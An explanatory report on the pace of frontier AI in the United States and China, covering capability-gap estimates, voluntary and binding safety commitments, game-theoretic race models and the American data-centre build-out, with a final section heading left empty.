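# What sets the pace of frontier AI in the United States and China, and what makes each commit to safety measures

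## Pace, safety commitments and where the two countries stand

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. People use these models to write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Officials in both countries worry about other things the models can do, most of all breaking into computer networks. The pace of each country's progress and the reasons its companies and government adopt or drop safety measures have become matters of foreign policy as well as engineering.

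A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest in the world at the time. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, every model at the very top between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models were some months behind. This gap comes up in almost every American argument about safety rules, because a rule that slows American companies looks riskier the closer their Chinese competitors are.

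### How companies build a frontier model

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3*. In pre-training, thousands of specialised chips process a huge stock of text and code and adjust the parameters until the network predicts the next fragment well. In post-training, the company gives the network tasks whose results it can score, such as repairing a program that must then pass its tests, and reinforces whatever led to good scores. Throughout, researchers run smaller experiments to find out which designs and data deserve a full-sized run.

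Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute (computing power) would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. Pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7% over the same period.

The pace of a country's AI therefore depends on its chips, people, data and knowledge of what works. Most analysts treat chips as the tightest constraint. But each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so even a large compute advantage gives only a modest lead in time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about sixteen times the compute of the Chinese ones and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months.

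The other inputs favour China less than people often suppose. Qian reports that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Companies in both countries draw their pre-training data from much the same, mostly Western internet, where about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of little use to an AI company without chips. A company behind the frontier can also take a shortcut by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, or by copying methods that the leaders have already paid to discover.

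Companies can also slow themselves down by halting a training run, limiting the compute used for the next model, or holding a finished model back for more testing. Holding a model back delays public access but may have little effect on the capability inside the company, which makes progress harder to measure from outside.

### Measuring pace

Pace is how fast the best AI capability available in a country rises. A single test measures this poorly, because the best models eventually get nearly all of it right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale. On it, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 125.8, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154.0.

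Most of that rise came late. Epoch AI found that the best score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, reaching a pace of about 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, using data to September 2026, put it at 14. The scale is arbitrary, but 15 points is roughly the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The evaluation group METR uses a different measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. That length also began to grow faster in 2024, by 40% from October. It is therefore much more certain that progress sped up than by how much.

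One consequence is that leads are short. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Epoch AI calculated that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### The gap between the two countries

A capability gap is the time between one country reaching a given capability and the other reaching it. To measure it with an index, one picks a score and finds the first model from each country to reach it. For a score of 144 in Epoch AI's table, the first American model was Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0), which Google released in preview on 25 March 2025. The first Chinese model was Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.3), which Alibaba released on 25 July 2025, four months later. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The shortest gap was four months and the longest was 14.

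This method gives only a rough estimate of the gap. Epoch's confidence intervals are 141.8 to 146.1 for the Google model and 141.9 to 148.4 for Alibaba's, so either model could be stronger. The estimate also depends on which score is used for the comparison. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 146.8, while the leading Chinese releases of that autumn and winter (Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2) all score about 145. When DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December, the gap at o3's level was therefore already more than seven months and had not closed.

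The best-documented estimate for 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put that model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when capability and difficulty match and approaches one as capability increasingly exceeds difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.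 On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about twelve times as high.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. The choice of tests accounts for most of the disagreement. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics, and on GPQA-Diamond, a public test of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, the scores were 44% and 78%. On the non-public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which test abstract reasoning, they were 46% and 79%. The hidden tests deserve more weight because a developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but can hardly do so for a hidden one.

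The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects CAISI of a political agenda and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap where CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The suspicion has some basis, since NIST's announcement of an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check its set-up, and arrived at a figure close to Epoch's average. The eight-month estimate therefore looks sound, though there is much less evidence that the gap was widening by the spring of 2026.

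Several lower estimates of the gap measure something different. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. That estimate covers only cyber tasks and compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes the same kind of comparison for the newer GLM-5.3.

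Epoch AI's much-quoted figure of four months, from May 2026, covers general capability, but it also compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. It can stand in for the gap between China and the United States only while the best open models are Chinese, the best closed ones are American, and no Chinese company keeps a stronger model closed. Epoch AI also gives the gap as 8 index points, which the frontier takes more than six months to gain at its recent pace. The same comparison can yield two different lags because capability improves in jumps, so the time between two releases need not match the time implied by the trend.

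Even within cyber, the result varies with the task. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine and scored how far a model got towards a working attack. K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models, tested with their safeguards off, gained full control of the target on 20 of the flaws, and K3 on none. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may matter more than its average to someone defending a weakly protected network.

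The smallest published estimates of the gap are given as percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, as reported by Business Today (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on the benchmark LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing how long the leaders took to gain the last few points. CAISI's results for V4 Pro also show that a model can be nearly level with the leaders in mathematics but far behind them in unfamiliar programming work.

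All the figures in months share a weakness because they measure the time between public releases. ChinaTalk's essay argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead. The two months are the essayist's personal estimate, but adjusting the lead upward seems right.

Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had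 changed its method in the meantime and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which partly explains the drop. The Tom's Hardware article also gives an estimate that tighter controls on chips and distillation could lead to a nine-month gap, but nobody has yet measured such a gap.

Most of the evidence for 2026 suggests that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months, counted by public release. For Kimi K3, thezvi guesses a lag of at least four months and most likely six, which is at the low end of that range. He adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that the same delay covers more capability because progress is faster.

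### Safety commitments

A safety commitment is a public promise to test, limit, disclose or halt AI development for safety reasons. These promises differ in who can enforce them and who can undo them.

The weakest kind is the voluntary pledge. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Zhipu from China. They promised to publish, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if those measures fell short. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and no government can penalise a breach.

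A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy that sets out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. The Seoul signatories each promised to write one. A framework constrains a company somewhat more than a general pledge does, because it is specific enough for outsiders to compare with the company's conduct, but the company can still rewrite it at any time. Binding law applies even to companies that never volunteered, courts or regulators can impose penalties for breaking it, and only a legislature or a government can change it.

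Only an agreement between states could restrain American and Chinese developers at the same time, so it ranks first. But no court can enforce it against the two governments, so it lasts only while each side can check on the other and prefers the agreement to having none. A commitment with more legal force also doesn't necessarily demand more. A law that requires a company to publish a safety plan may change its conduct less than a voluntary promise to stop training, if the company keeps the promise.

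### Four drivers and the word "race"

Four forces could plausibly affect both pace and safety commitments. Political leaders can make data centres easier to build, sign or revoke safety rules, and open or refuse talks with the other country. National capacity, meaning a country's chips, electricity, money and skilled people, limits what leaders and companies can do. The effect of strategic competition depends on what each government believes about its rival. A government that thinks its rival is close behind may drop a precaution, or may seek a common rule if it fears the rival's accidents as much as its successes. Private firms decide what to train, when to release it and which promises to make, under pressure from investors, customers and their own staff.

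The four drivers are hard to separate in practice. When Washington restricts chip sales to China, political leaders make the decision, competition motivates it, and the restrictions affect Chinese capacity and then Chinese firms. A claim that one driver caused a change therefore needs evidence of what would have happened without that driver.

Whether to call the contest a race is disputed. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts. Qian rejects the idea of a race. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She thinks talk of a race lumps frontier capability together with electricity, talent, exports and everyday adoption, so people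 take a Chinese strength in any of them as evidence that China is about to win, even while its models consistently trail on benchmarks.

Sacks and Qian largely agree on the size of the gap, but he considers a lead of some months thin, while she sees a lag that persists year after year as a reason for calm. Which view is right depends on what China could do with a lead and how quickly. Benchmark scores are poor evidence about either, so more measurement will not settle the disagreement.

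ChinaTalk's essay compares China to a cyclist who saves effort by riding in the leader's slipstream. If much of China's speed comes from following, then an American slowdown would slow China too. The usual picture of two runners in separate lanes leaves this out, yet it still shapes policy. When Kimi K3 went to the top of a coding leaderboard in July 2026, NDTV reported, Sacks took it as proof that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

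## What models of a technology race predict

Game theory can help clarify how much caution a lead of some months allows. A theorist building a race model specifies the competitors, their options and how much they value each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Most of the numerical inputs are guesses, so the resulting risk estimates are not forecasts. Theorists can still use the models to find out which circumstances lead competitors to drop precautions, and how much the familiar argument about a race to the bottom depends on its assumptions.

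### Lead and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

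A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the share of the value that the team loses if its rival wins. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that setting the value of a disaster at 0 for everyone assumes that it harms all competitors equally, so none can expect to escape it.

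Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by accepting a safety level below s − D. Its own AI would then work with a probability just under s − D, and that is also what overtaking is worth to it. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays only if

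s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the follower to overtake, which is D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive the same formula for the case in which all capabilities are public.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk drops to 50%. The follower could then overtake by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, but this would be worth about 0.3 to it, the same as staying behind (0.6 × 0.5). When enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken. But if the two teams are level, any enmity at all leads both to take no precautions.

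This formula expresses the lead, D, as a fraction of the speed a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete ones. If complete safety would delay a project by 30 months, a six-month lead is a D of 0.2. If the delay would be only six months, the same lead is a D of 1, and the leader can be completely safe even against a bitter rival. There is no good estimate of that delay, so a gap of six to eight months between American and Chinese models could give the leader ample room for precautions or almost none.

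### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners, which lowers the risk in every version of the model. The paper's formulas give the following disaster risks for full enmity and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
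| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

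The paper calls the effect of information surprising. In its model, ignorance is always safest, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has no near-tie to react to. When both µ and enmity are low, full public information can be safer than private information, but is still less safe than ignorance. In 2013 the paper described AI research as close to the first row of the table, because people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Public leaderboards and capability indices have since moved the field towards the last row, at least for models that companies have released.

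### Pacing along a safety threshold

Teams in that model choose once and the game ends with the first AI, whereas real developers can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents how advanced safety research is or how prepared institutions are, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one.

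Disaster can't occur while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is a distance x above it, disaster occurs at a rate of λ₀ + φ(x), where φ(x) starts at zero and never falls as the distance grows. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until safety catches up, which takes a time of x/g.

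What two tied firms do in the cooperative equilibrium depends on where they stand:

- below the threshold they race, since speed carries no risk there;
- at the threshold they advance at speed g, exactly as fast as safety does;
- somewhat above it they both pause until safety has caught up;
- far above it they race again, because the wait would cost them more in lost growth and exposure than it is worth.

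The cutoff between pausing and racing is the distance at which waiting and racing forever have the same payoff. If capabilities get far enough ahead of safety, self-interested firms give up on restraint, so an agreement to slow down should be easier to reach early than late.

Whether the cooperative equilibrium exists depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, rising rate. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the effective hazard is lower than that, both do better by racing, so joint pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down alone loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a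 leader does better by slowing alone for a while. If the hazard is between these two figures, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in this middle range between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Two firms level with the threshold would each get 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing, in units of their current profit. Yet a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival draws level. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took much the same position in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he replied "I think so", according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

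Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all widen the range in which pacing is possible. In the model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms also counted any of society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain and the range in which both always race would shrink. They model profit-seeking firms and say only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

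Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a lag L, it can race secretly during that time and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. At g = 0.5, six months of secret racing give it a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. This is an argument for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a company's models, who could reveal progress before deployment.

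In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. A firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that information is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the older model is static, so it leaves out observation and coordination over time. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a firm to cut corners, but knowing that the rival has slowed down lets the firm slow down too. A report on a company's unreleased models would usually reveal both how close the company is and whether it has slowed down, and neither model shows which effect would be stronger.

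### Predictions for the United States and China

A longer lead and lower enmity both allow more safety. If the models are right, American precautions should weaken when Chinese models get close and recover when the gap widens. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, which follows this logic. In terms of the four drivers, national capacity largely determines D, political leaders' beliefs about the other country determine much of e, and private firms choose s.

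A measure that holds China back increases the lead, D, but it may also increase enmity by convincing Beijing that an American victory would be intolerable. If D rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety stays at 0.5, although the larger lead alone would have raised it.

There is a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Risk appetite alone did not explain their choices. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but its size can't be estimated for governments or company boards from players in a stylised game.

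It is much less clear how far these predictions apply to states. A government might measure a disaster by its victims rather than by lost profits, as a company does, which favours restraint. But governments also care about relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. In this model, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure even if nothing goes wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

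Theorists also disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster slows anyone down, and the answer depends on whether one side's restraint changes the other's behaviour. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the fear has no effect, however large the disaster. A player suffers the catastrophe whoever deploys first, so it doesn't affect that player's choice between moving now and letting the rival move. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's restraint can lead its rival to slow down too, which reduces the danger, so the fear does give a firm a reason to slow down.

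*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the think tank RAND, presents a series of models of the United States and China. In a single round, each country's best policy is to sabotage the other, although mutual cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike worsen the outcome. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative risks to both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

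### What the models leave out

In practice a follower copies the leader, but the 2013 model treats each team's capability as independent of its rival's. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the follower's monthly progress as its own research plus a fixed fraction of its gap to the leader. The second part shrinks as the follower catches up, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its measured lead suggests. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower starts six months behind, initially gets 81% of its progress from copying, and takes 12 months to draw level. If the leader keeps racing, copying makes its lead grow more slowly than its spending would suggest, and D/e includes neither effect.

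The models also omit the number of firms inside each country. The leader's safety depends on its lead over the nearest rival, which for an American company is usually another American company. Leads among the top companies are short, so a national lead over China of six to eight months may give an individual company very little room to slow down for safety.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies this domestic race, again for an illustrative scenario. Three laboratories compete to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Each laboratory races because it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, including a better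 chance at the commercial prize, but counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds. It accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay.

If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls to 57%. Gan takes the assumed racing time and the assumed 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assuming a lower risk narrows the difference considerably. The finding that one company's restraint has a weak effect is more robust than the specific figures.

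In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. If the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In Gan's paper on international agreements, by contrast, domestic laboratories already follow a common rule. Neither model includes a company that must weigh a domestic rival close behind it against a Chinese one further back.

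Root also leaves out domestic politics, treating each country as a single actor with a single set of aims. But the officials who talk about enmity are not the managers who choose safety levels, and both have other reasons for what they do. An administration that dislikes regulation can cite China whether or not China is its motive. Sacks's use of Kimi K3 to argue against regulation fits the race model, but it fits equally well with a government that wanted light rules all along. The disappearance of a safety measure as the gap narrows is therefore weak evidence for the model unless something rules out the domestic explanation.

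Finally, the models assume that more safety always means less speed. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the 2013 paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* finds that competition drives safety to a minimum, on the condition that alignment work slows the growth of capability. If each unit of safety in the 2013 model reduces speed by only k units, the same derivation gives a leader's safety of D/(ke). With D = 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

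Gan's model suggests that competition would offset part of such a gain, because laboratories race faster when safety research becomes more productive. In the model, this offsets between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. However, k differs greatly from one precaution to another. Work that makes a model follow instructions reliably may cost a company nothing, since customers pay for it, whereas halting a training run slows the company for as long as the halt lasts. Under competitive pressure, companies are therefore likely to keep the first kind of measure and abandon the second.

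## The American data-centre build-out and Chinese computing capacity

In the race models, a country's lead depends largely on its capacity, and in AI the scarcest part of that capacity is compute. American companies pay for most of their compute with private money. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI chips and the data centres that house them. China's largest technology companies spend about a seventh as much and cannot get enough advanced chips.

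### How spending becomes capability

Capital spending is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. It gives an early sign of how much compute a company will have, because sites take a long time to build. The four companies' total for 2025 was $410 billion, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) records that their forecasts for 2026 rose during the year.

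| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but most frontier developers rent theirs from companies like these, so the owner is often not the user.

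Engineers usually measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can use at one time, in megawatts. Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. By that month, Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings at Abilene in Texas, which Epoch AI converts to 618 megawatts (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

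More chips allow larger training runs, more experiments and more post-training, which produce better models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. They use the rest to test more approaches and serve more customers.

Research speed rises by a smaller proportion than compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that 3.5 times the compute might make a laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast. This is close to a square-root rule, under which doubling compute makes research about 40% faster.

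Better models then bring in customers. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $20 billion in 2025. Axios reported on 29 September 2026 that the figure had reached nearly $70 billion, but it cited unnamed sources and OpenAI has not confirmed the number. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unconfirmed Reuters report based on one source. Companies that rent out chips gain too. In the third quarter, sales at Microsoft's cloud business Azure grew 48% and Google's cloud sales more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*.

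But AI revenue does not yet pay for the build-out. Even if both unconfirmed figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four large companies plan to spend. Older businesses such as advertising and online retail have covered most of the difference, but investment now takes nearly all the cash the four companies generate. From January to September 2026, they invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. That left about $1.3 billion, compared with $144.3 billion a year earlier. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

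To raise more money, the companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet also planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

The American pace therefore depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn later. At the end of October, Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day as investors worried about slower advertising growth and the cost of AI, although its cloud business was booming. None of the four companies responded with a large spending cut. Bank of America expects the big data-centre operators to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave their combined cash flow negative by about $163 billion.

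### Memory chips and electricity

Some limits on the build-out are physical. A processor can work only on data that has reached it, so most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data through thousands of tiny connections. Few companies can make HBM or join it to a processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how, by May 2026, demand for AI chips was straining supplies of HBM and advanced processors, as well as the capacity to join them. Supply problems also led Microsoft to cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

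Electricity may become a tighter limit than chips. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028, roughly the demand of fifty sites the size of Colossus 2. A developer can wait for a connection to the public grid, which may require new power lines, or build its own power station. Building one avoids the wait for a connection but still requires environmental permits.

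Requests for grid connections are a poor guide to how much capacity companies will build. By August 2026, the queue at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, held requests for 474 gigawatts from more than 1,800 projects, about five times the grid's record demand. Thomas Gleeson, who heads the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Developers can file similar requests for several sites and build only one. In September, ERCOT conditionally put projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

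### The Texas pause

The Texas state government has tried to slow the build-out. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, responded by pausing its group study and its approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more to draw power. The pause affected about 300 large projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). It did not apply to smaller sites, to projects with their own power stations or to parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid.

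Abbott closed part of that gap on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data-centre projects until the projects had completed the audit. The agency halted air and water permits, which developers may need for on-site power stations (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Abbott's stated reasons were household electricity bills, grid reliability and water use. The pause could slow AI development, but it was not an AI safety commitment and had nothing to do with China.

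The permit freeze lasted eight weeks. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished the audit. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the separate grid pause.

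KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the audited projects had answered the state's questions by 3 December. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the utility commission a week later. The outcome also depends on the next governor, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November. She takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature writes stricter rules.

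The pause probably had little effect on the compute available to companies in 2026. Work at Abilene continued, and Epoch AI estimates that its last two buildings came online around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. Kern reports that the projects going ahead tend to have a customer and their own power supply. Delayed grid connections matter more for sites due to open in 2027 or 2028, so any slowdown will come later, and it could be small if developers move their projects to other states.

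### Chinese money, electricity and chips

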